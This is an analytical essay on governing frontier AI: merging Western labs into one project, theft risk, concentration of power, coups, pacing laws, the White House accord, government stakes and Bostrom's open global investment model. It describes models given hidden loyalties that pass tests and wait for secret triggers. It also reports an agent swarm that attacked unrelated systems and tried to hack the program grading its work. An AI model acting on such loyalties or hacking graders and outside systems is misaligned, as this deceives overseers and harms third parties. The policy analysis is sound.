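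Some security risks grow with the size of a project rather than the number of projects. In the forum discussion, Hadshar gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and hired heavily to beat China, the new project might have 1,000 people who could leak or spy, instead of 300. She also thought the government could bring two to five separate projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and maybe the fifth. If she is right, security is a reason for the government to protect the labs but not to merge them.

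A critic in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three labs it has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33 percent. If the attempts are independent, the agency has about a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.67³) of succeeding at least once. For three labs to be as safe as one, its chance against each would have to fall to about 21 percent.

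The calculation treats a theft from any lab as equally bad, which is fair only if the labs are about equally advanced. It also assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If the same government agency protected all three labs, their defenses would tend to hold or fail together, and the chance of losing at least one set of weights would be lower than 70 percent.

Another commenter questioned whether a merger would attract more theft, since a model with given abilities is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it. The reply was that if the US government put everything into one project, Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe that AGI was what mattered and that the United States meant to dominate.

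Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization would probably do more to limit proliferation than to prevent theft by China. Stronger security would keep out criminals and weaker states, but China is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive to break in.

### A worked example of the American lead

These effects pull in different directions, so merging the American labs could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the separate labs would reach AGI seven months before China. Merging them pools their computing power, which speeds them up by five months, but the reorganization and new bureaucracy delay them by three. China then speeds up by four months if it has enough chips for its own crash program, which cuts the lead to five months, or by only one month if it doesn't, which raises the lead to eight.

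| Change in the US lead, in months | China has the chips to respond | China is short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with separate labs | 7 | 7 |
| Pooled computing power | +5 | +5 |
| Reorganization and bureaucracy | −3 | −3 |
| Faster Chinese program | −4 | −1 |
| Lead after merging | 5 | 8 |

If China stole the finished weights, the lead would shrink to one month, however large it had been. If the chance of theft from the separate labs is 50 percent, their lead averages four months. When China has plenty of chips, merging lengthens that average only if it cuts the chance of theft below 25 percent. When China is short of chips, merging lengthens it even if theft becomes more likely, as long as the chance stays below about 57 percent.

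In this example, merging looks best when China can't respond, which is also when the United States least needs a bigger lead. China's shortage of computing power in late 2026 makes the right-hand column more plausible than it seemed two years earlier. But a longer lead reduces danger only if the project uses it to slow down, and it also brings its holder closer to a decisive lead.

### More power in one place

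Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would increase the concentration of power than they are about how much. A single project would have more resources than any of the labs it replaced, and no rivals with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government, since a president's attention is limited and five labs would keep more independence than one.

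A single Western project would probably leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI, because competing firms have to sell good products early and cheaply to keep their customers. A monopolist could sell weaker models at a high markup and use the best ones to strengthen its own position. One critic thought people could surely wait a few more years for better AI. Davidson replied that he was worried less about the wait itself than about the massive imbalance of power, with lasting effects, that could arise if only some people had extremely capable AI during those years.

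The argument that several projects would give wider access to AI than one is weaker now that competing labs keep their strongest models in-house. But the labs still release models good enough to compete with one another, and a monopolist would not have that reason to release good models.

Good design could reduce the concentration. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. It could require the project to be open about its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Hadshar and Davidson don't find this reassuring, because such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. They haven't seen a plan that explains what would make a project keep to its limits once it became hugely powerful.

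This is the main reason they think centralization is probably bad overall, though they call the question very uncertain and caution against being confident of its benefits. They list several ways they could be wrong. It may be impossible to secure more than one project, or regulation may fail to restrain competing labs. China may be unable to speed up. Someone may design a single project that reliably shares its models and resists a coup. Merging could even spread power more widely if bureaucracy slowed the Americans so much that China kept up, though this is unlikely.

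Much also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a resulting disaster below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept their reasoning about power and still prefer one project, because which people hold power matters little if an AI is about to take it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that merging might not help even then, because a fiercer race with China would raise the same risk. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a general problem with plans for AI, since measures that prevent one kind of catastrophe may make another more likely, particularly when they involve a choice between controlling AI tightly and distributing it widely.

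### Three ways to seize power with AI

The worst result of concentrated power would be a permanent dictatorship. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that could help a small group take over a country.

AI workers could be openly loyal to a leader, who would then no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A rule that military AI must follow the chain of command would give the commander an army that never disobeys, unless another rule required the AI to refuse illegal orders.

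Somebody with access to a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests but quietly serve that person's interests, for instance by giving slanted advice or waiting for a secret trigger. If it then helped to develop its successors, it could give them the same loyalty. Government departments and the armed forces might eventually adopt one of these successors without knowing whom it served.

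Exclusive access to the best AI is dangerous even if the AI has no special loyalties. A few people could have the equivalent of a huge expert staff for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons, while their opponents had much weaker models or none. The danger would be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when a model a few months old might be useless against the newest one.

A chief executive and a president have different opportunities, and different people are in a position to stop them.

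| Route | A company's executives | A head of state | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loyal AI workforce | Can replace their own staff but command no army or police | Can put AI into the armed forces and government agencies | Models that refuse illegal orders; limits on how much military AI one person can direct |
| Hidden loyalties | Control the training | Needs help from a developer, unless the state runs the training | Outside audits; rival labs able to test the model |
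| Exclusive access | Already have their strongest models in-house | Needs a lab's cooperation, legal compulsion or a state project | Competitors of similar strength; access for legislators, courts and auditors |

Executives have more direct access to the AI, while a head of state has more control over the means of force. As long as private companies train the models, a president who wanted a secretly loyal army would have to find someone at a lab willing to build it, and an executive would have to get a compromised model past the military's own tests. A government project would remove the president's obstacle, because the training staff and the soldiers would be in the same chain of command. Aschenbrenner's case for such a project relies on courts, Congress and disobedient officers to restrain the president, but they would have to do so without the help of an independent lab.

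A private monopoly would be safer in one respect, because its owners would still have no army. But the armed forces would have only one AI supplier, and no other developer could check its models with equal skill. With several suppliers, the military could use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's, and it would not have to depend on a single company for all its weapons.

Having several labs does not remove the danger. Hadshar and Davidson concede that fierce competition gives a chief executive a good excuse for moving fast and skipping internal checks, which would make it easier to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. A president could also cooperate with the head of one lab, and the other labs would then have to notice in time. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protections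 against a coup into any single project from the start.

### The One Ring

Someone who accepted all these safeguards might still object to a single leader. A deliberately one-sided argument for that view is that a sole AGI project would be like the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its bearer immense power and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good.

The choice between one project and several is partly about legitimacy. A project strong enough to take over the world would leave all other countries, organizations and people dependent on its goodwill. They might be happy with what it did, but they would still have lost something, just as a slave with a kind master is not free. By ordinary standards, it is fair to gain influence by persuading people or selling them things they want, but not to suddenly gain the power to overrule everyone. Even a large coalition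 of countries would have this problem if its citizens had not agreed to the project and could not oversee it, and their consent would be hard to get during a rapid intelligence explosion.

The argument also offers an ordinary explanation of how power might corrupt people. Most people behave decently partly because they live among others of roughly equal power, whose help and good opinion they need. Someone with overwhelming power no longer needs either. The same could happen to an organization. Few people would trust an AI with the future because its developers said it meant well, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether a human can be trusted with it either.

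Two or three projects could relieve much of this worry by keeping one another in check, although they might collude, and even three projects would leave a lot of power in few hands. The case doesn't rule out ever creating a single leader. Separate developers might be unable to agree on high safety standards, and one project could be the best option available. The advice is to trust the founders of such a project more if they openly admit what is wrong with it. This is a modest safeguard, since the founders may not stay in charge.

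### More projects, more gambles

One argument for a single project applies even if the labs don't race. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe AIs and others are misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Each additional project adds another draw. If each draw carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, three independent projects together carry a risk of about 14 percent.

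The argument holds only if a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good. The commenter thinks it does, because destroying is easier than protecting. People are easy to kill and threaten, and an engineered pandemic may be much cheaper to start than to stop. If one lab builds a safe AI and another builds a dangerous one three months later, the safe one may not have had time to make much difference. The commenter would rather have one tightly controlled project that inspects each AI carefully, uses the safe ones for safety research and draws again only when confident of the result.

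Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe. She was more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one that faced powerful, well-behaved systems. Davidson thought that a single responsible lab could rescue the situation by finding a safety method that others could use, by proving that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or by showing that careful development can be profitable. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved the safety problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

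Using Davidson's figures, if each of five labs has an independent two-in-five chance of making its AI safe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent, and the chance that all five succeed is about 1 percent. Five labs are therefore far better than one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but far worse if a single failure is enough to ruin everything. The commenter doubted that a successful lab would give its methods to competitors, because those methods are valuable trade secrets. Convincing evidence of danger might get the government to stop the other labs, but the commenter regards that as centralization in many respects. The evidence might instead persuade the labs' leaders, which would perhaps allow one to three years before many other developers caught up.

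Davidson suspected that one success would matter more than one failure for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that threatened everyone. The argument for a single project would therefore be strongest when AI was superhuman, but that is also when a single project would give its leaders the most power. In a later exchange, he was more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

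A single project would at least be easier to stop. If its researchers saw signs that a model was deceiving them, they could study the problem without falling behind an American rival. Fewer people would also have to agree to a pause. A government could get some of the same benefit by requiring every lab to get its approval before a major training run. The commenter thinks regulation that strict already amounts to centralization. Davidson disagrees, because several organizations would still have the technology.

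### Whether the labs will merge anyway

Some people want to design a good single project now because they expect one sooner or later. They think it could come about through rising training costs, a decisive lead by the top lab, or government intervention for national security. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is possible but not inevitable.

Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. The government can get what it wants through defense contracts and partnerships with several firms.

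Hadshar and Davidson propose keeping the leader from getting too far ahead. Regulators could supervise how it trains and uses its AI, and require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its strongest one. Hadshar and Davidson think these measures could make a decisive lead very unlikely if governments carried them out well. But selling the weights would put them on more computers, and spies would need to break into only one buyer's systems to steal them.

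### One project to train the models and many firms to sell them

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* describes a compromise that would centralize only the dangerous and expensive part of the work. A single body would do all the pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. The same body would test the models for catastrophic risks. It could train them further only for pre-training and testing purposes, which include making AI agents that help with the research. More than five private companies would then fine-tune the models, training them further for particular tasks and kinds of behavior. These companies would also build products, sell access and test the safety of particular uses.

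Only one body in the West could then train a larger model, so American labs would have nobody to race at that stage. The public would still get competing products at competitive prices. The central body could not charge monopoly prices, and the law would forbid it to use its AI to lobby or influence public opinion. Outsiders would watch it closely to make sure it complied.

The plan deals best with the worry about access. It does less about hidden loyalties, since a loyalty planted during pre-training could reach every company's products at once, and the companies might not know how to find it. The central body would also have the newest models first, along with AI agents that could improve them, and an intelligence explosion would start there. The companies could check it only while it kept supplying them on equal terms, so whoever decided which companies got the models would have a great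 deal of power. The plan's supporters admit that more work is needed to find out whether such limits could hold.

Drawing the line between the stages would also be harder than the plan suggests. Labs now get a good deal of their models' ability from training that follows pre-training, so the companies might race on that training instead. Chinese labs could also distill any model sold to the public, a risk that a wholly secret project would avoid.

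The other compromise keeps the labs separate and has an outside authority control how fast they advance. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes such a plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, perhaps over a decade, and the United States and China could verify the slowdown. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. This would reduce racing without creating a single project, but it needs China's consent, whereas the United States could merge its labs by itself.

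## Private companies with public owners or supervisors

A government can gain a good deal of control over AI companies without merging them or building AI itself. It can ask them for promises, regulate them, buy some of their shares, buy most of their shares, or take them over completely. All five options had supporters in the United States in 2026, and each would let the state decide different things.

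| Arrangement | What the state could decide | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing, though it can embarrass a company that breaks its word | Whether the companies keep their promises |
| Binding supervision | What companies must test and report and, if the law says so, whether they may train or release a model | What to build, whom to hire, what to do with the profits |
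| Minority stake | As much as its votes allow, plus any veto it negotiates | Anything the other shareholders can outvote |
| Majority stake | Who sits on the board, if the shares carry ordinary votes | Daily management, unless its directors take that over |
| Full nationalization | What to train, when to release it and who may use it | Whether the researchers stay |

A regulator that can forbid a training run has more control over a dangerous model than a government with 5 percent of the stock. The US government also already has some powers over AI companies, such as the supply-chain-risk designation it used against Anthropic.

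### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord says that companies with frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

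1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
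4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. But the day before the signing, Trump had said in an interview that regulation could put AI companies out of business.

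A company that ignored the accord would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president, but no fine. The commitments might still help a company's safety team win internal arguments, though events at OpenAI suggest how they could fail. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, more monitoring would not have fixed the problem, because staff had already noticed the danger and their superiors ignored them. The accord's remedy is the board committee, but OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release.

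### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei had asked for much more than this on September 12. His essay proposed "pacing", his term for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training altogether. The idea already had support inside the labs. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary.

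The recent acceleration of AI research worried Amodei, and so did an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

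He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time on preventing misalignment.

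The three steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order. The evaluators Anthropic has agreed to host would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Labs in democratic countries would coordinate to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Any agreement with authoritarian states would depend on finding ways to verify that they complied.

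The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They risked little by agreeing, since none had to slow down before the others did. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that Washington had passed no new law by early December, and quotes Amodei's conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

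### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines what such a law should contain. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Risk assessment: a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
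- Testing and auditing: the government or licensed outside organizations would test the models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier lab would have to host them, as Anthropic now does voluntarily.
- A speed limit: a lab would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Pacing: a lab could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

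The power to block training would make the biggest difference. Supervisors usually check a product before it goes on sale, but the leading labs already use their strongest models in-house, and an intelligence explosion could begin with a model that is never sold. The first, second and fourth principles all apply before a model goes on sale. Together they would let a government learn that a lab was pulling far ahead, and stop it, before the lead became decisive.

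The law's details would determine whether it had this effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the government's testing center, must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI hasn't finished by a deadline, the developer can go ahead anyway. Under those rules, review by an understaffed agency would be little more than a formality. Since there are only about five frontier labs, the institute suggests that the government might get the tests done sooner by running them itself than by waiting for a new industry of private assessors to develop.

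Karpf asked who would pay Anthropic's embedded evaluators and whether they could stay independent. A framework that Anthropic published in June partly addresses these questions. It would require labs to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from shopping for a lenient one. The lab would still pay the evaluator but would have less freedom to choose one. The framework would also require a risk report at least every six months, reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, and civil penalties for false statements.

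### How much a waiting period would slow

Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable, although safety and security teams can use it immediately. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, moved more than a hundred technical staff toward safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

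They still go further than Anthropic's prospectus, which made limits on the company's pace depend on the rest of the industry. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI takes over improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The waits Amodei proposes for the law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for.

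But 12 to 18 months is also longer than the American lead over China, which most estimates put at four to nine months. The real loss would be smaller, since a lab could continue its research with older models during each wait, and Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to distill. Amodei also wants tighter export controls to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees with him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for one or two waits, but a full series would probably require China to slow down too.

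### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping regulation to suit themselves. He argued that large labs could afford the fixed costs of compliance but startups couldn't. He added that such rules would not work at all for the many small, customized models that businesses now use.

Amodei's proposal answers much of this by covering only companies at or near the frontier. A startup that adapts a small model for accountants would be exempt. A startup trying to reach the frontier would have to comply, but it would already need billions of dollars for computing power, so the cost of audits would have little effect on whether it succeeded. The speed limit would also restrain the leader most, so a leading company that only wanted to stay ahead would be unlikely to request it.

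VandeHei and Allen's reply is that safety advocates have long warned about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This is true, but it doesn't fit well with the first reply. Covering small models would make Sacks's complaint about startups much stronger, but a law that left them out would do little about proliferation.

Amodei's position on other laws is better evidence against the charge. A company that wanted comfortable regulation would probably ask for one mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that following the law shouldn't shield a company from liability for negligence. The companies could still influence the regulator later, since it would need their expertise and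 might hire their former staff.

Sacks worries that the labs would capture the regulator, but a president might also use it to control them. An official who can stop a training run for safety reasons could also stop one because the company refused the Pentagon's terms. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that some judges will accept a national security explanation even when the government's decision looks like punishment. Setting written thresholds and letting licensed outside testers do part of the work would make it harder for a president to single out one lab without evidence.

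### Proposals for a public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders argued in an opinion piece around the start of June 2026 that the public should own half of the big AI companies. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He talked about making Americans partners in the AI revolution and said "it would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

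A smaller proposal came from the industry. In early July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI reportedly offered Washington such a stake in itself. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing such a stake in Anthropic.

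None of this has become policy. Congress has not adopted Sanders's plan. Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs in an interview with TIME published on October 1. When TIME asked why the government didn't take shares, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Altman's idea depends on companies giving up part of their value and on a president who was still undecided in that interview.

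The amounts would be large for the companies but modest for each citizen. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 per American, and a 50 percent stake would be worth $700 billion, or roughly $2,000 per American. These are not yearly payments. The stakes would be worth much more if a company gained a decisive lead and much of the economy came to depend on it.

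### Sharing profits and controlling the technology

Shares usually carry both a claim on profits and a vote, but the American government separated the two in two deals in 2025. It took about 10 percent of Intel, but accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. Trump told TIME that the stake had made about $60 billion. The government also let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel in return for a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

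Altman's 5 percent would resemble the Intel deal. It would give the public some of the money from AI and almost no say in how the labs build it. A golden share in an AI company could give the state a say but little of the money, for instance by letting it veto the sale of model weights or a training run above a certain size. However, regulation could give the state the same powers over every lab at once.

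A state that owned half of a company's shares might still not control it. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints every director, although it holds only about a quarter of the stock. At Anthropic, the Class A shares carry at most 49.9 percent of the general vote. If the state held half of them and the founders voted together against it, the state would have about 25 percent of that vote. It would have no vote on the directors elected by the trust, who make up a majority of the board. A law that gave the public half of each company would also have to change these voting rules to give the public a real say.

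People who mainly want to share the money have simpler options. The US government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger claim on those profits than a 5 percent stake would. But a stake can gain value even while a company reinvests everything and reports no taxable profit.

But a stake can also give the government a reason to regulate leniently. A safety agency that blocked a release would reduce the value of the government's own shares. Trump also pointed TIME to the government's cut of some Nvidia chip sales. The arrangement covers sales to China, so Washington earns money by letting its main rival buy computing power. The conflict of interest would grow with the size of the stake and would be worst for a company with a decisive lead.

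### The case for taking the companies over

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, about whether the people or a handful of rich men will control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether executives who warn of extinction are describing a real danger or inflating the value of their shares. In his view, neither kind of executive should be in charge. He also objects to a bill Anthropic supports, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

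Ackerman reads those thresholds as permission to kill up to 50 people. That goes too far, because a threshold for blocking a model in advance does not excuse harm the model does later, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable. The argument about visibility is stronger, but it supports inspection at least as well as seizure, and embedded evaluators would provide some of that inspection.

His plan would also be hard to carry out. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over orders and supplies but no clear right to confiscate a company. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without Congress's approval. Ackerman also worries that AI is becoming part of the security state, but nationalization would give the companies to the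 government that runs the security state, which in 2026 is the Trump administration.

In May, Taimur Baig, the chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former IMF economist, made a more cautious case in Singapore's Business Times for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), a reply in The Straits Times, summarizes their three reasons. First, AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, and states already control nuclear technology because it can serve both peace and war. Second, a few firms that run the systems whole economies depend on will turn their wealth into political power. Third, the public paid for much of the early research and produced the data, so it deserves a share of the returns, perhaps as a dividend from a sovereign wealth fund.

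### Owner or referee

Khanna doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons because inspectors can guard uranium, whereas AI consists of code and knowledge that has already spread to millions of laptops. He would divide the industry into layers. He thinks start-ups that build applications pose little catastrophic risk and need competition, while chips and data centers need export controls and testing standards. He considers state ownership worth discussing only for the frontier models at the top, and even there he would rather have the state act as a referee.

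His point about laptops is true of models whose weights are public, but not of the strongest ones, which run in large data centers that a few companies control. A state could guard those data centers. He also warns that state-owned labs would probably produce slower and less capable AI. People who fear a hostile rival will find that persuasive, but Amodei and most of his competitors are now asking for a slower pace.

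Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work and that people find out through competition. A government with a share in some firms would have to decide which of them to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

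Thierer's argument works well for an industry with several strong competitors, and he identifies a real danger that officials could favor companies in which the government owns a small stake. The argument is weaker once one company has a decisive lead, because that company no longer faces serious competition. The state would also struggle to tax a company that had become stronger than it, or to enforce general rules on it.

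The designers of a state-owned model would have to decide which sources it relies on and how it weighs competing values, and the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that those choices would change with the party in power. Private companies already make the same choices without being elected, but a user who dislikes one company's model can try another's.

A government could instead build its own AI alongside the private labs. The *National Security Case for AI* (2024) proposes publicly owned computing, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation of private AI firms. The private labs would keep their owners, and the state would have its own experts and a model to use if a supplier refused its terms. This would have given the Pentagon an alternative in its dispute with Anthropic. But a public lab would need an enormous budget to stay near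 the frontier, and if it succeeded, it would add another competitor to the race.

A government that seized an AI company might still lose its researchers. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and they could do the same to a government, at least until AI can do their work. American public ownership also would not make a lab accountable to people abroad. Foreigners who depended on its AI would have no vote in US elections and no claim on the public's share of the profits. Bostrom's proposal to let people everywhere own shares in the leading company is attractive partly because it would give them a stake.

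## Bostrom's proposal for open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI, while each company's host country regulates it. An American public stake in the AI labs, by contrast, would leave out the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. Bostrom regards his proposal as an improved version of the status quo and thinks it gives people a reason to resist nationalization. He isn't firmly committed to it but wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

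When Bostrom wrote the paper, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Most foreigners could invest in those two only indirectly, through listed companies that owned part of them. Anthropic's listing brought the world closer to his model. Anthropic (2026) reported a final sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about 6 percent of the company at the valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion cited in *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026).

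### The five elements

The proposal starts with wide international shareholding. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including those of rival states, could all buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities that exist to benefit all of humanity would own a significant portion. Some shares could carry extra votes while paying the same profits as ordinary shares. Everyone might be able to buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy those with extra votes.

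Foreigners will hesitate to invest if the host government might seize the company once it succeeds, so the proposal also needs protection against expropriation. The United States could promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could keep some data centers and intellectual property abroad, where a seizure at home would not reach them. Bostrom even considers remote kill switches that would shut down American data centers unless enough foreign countries kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed messages from four, they would shut down if six or more countries stayed silent.

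Washington seems unlikely to accept foreign kill switches on its most important computers. Storing model weights in several countries would also give spies more places to steal them. Bostrom puts more weight on letting political and business leaders own shares in the company, which gives them a personal reason to protect it. Multinationals do something similar when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors to build in countries with unreliable courts.

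Stronger corporate governance could mean a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight. Bostrom gives little more detail, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that meeting more often won't keep a board in control if the company's staff can all leave.

The host government would set the framework in which the company operates. It could ban unsafe products, vet technical staff and halt development until the company met safety standards. But Bostrom thinks written rules would be too slow to keep up with an intelligence explosion, just as nobody can run a military campaign by issuing regulations. Officials might therefore need to meet the company's leaders regularly or work inside the company. At the extreme, the government and the company could form a public-private partnership.

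Finally, countries could add international agreements, such as shared safety rules, arms control or non-aggression pacts. The model can start without them, which Bostrom considers one of its main attractions.

### One leading company or several

Bostrom uses "OGI-1" for the version with a single leading company and "OGI-N" for the version with several. He does not favor either version. His main example is US-OGI-1, with a single company in the United States, although other countries could host such companies.

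To create a single leader, the US government could subsidize one company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy those competitors. It could also license only that company to develop AGI. The leader could then pause for safety work without another lab overtaking it. If several companies were developing AGI instead, one that refused to sell a harmful product might lose the business to another, but no single board would have so much power. Investors who didn't know which company would win could buy shares in all of them.

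A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* pointed out that a Chinese version of the model would face weaker property rights and more interference from the ruling party. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable.

### Comparison with Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with a national Manhattan Project and two kinds of international project. One would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory run jointly by its member states. The other would resemble Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also uses Intelsat as a model.

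The ratings below come from *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), an article for the website AISafety.info. They follow Bostrom where he expressed an opinion, but many are the website's own judgments.

| Criterion | OGI-1 | OGI-N | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI companies' openness to it | Medium | Medium to high | Low | Low | Low |
| Who can invest | The public | The public | Nobody | Nobody | Governments |
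| Who shares in benefits or control | Investors, host government | Investors, host government | Host government | All governments | All governments |
| Who controls the project | Host government, lab leaders | Host government, lab leaders | Host government | UN or all governments | Participating governments |
| Massive government funding | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
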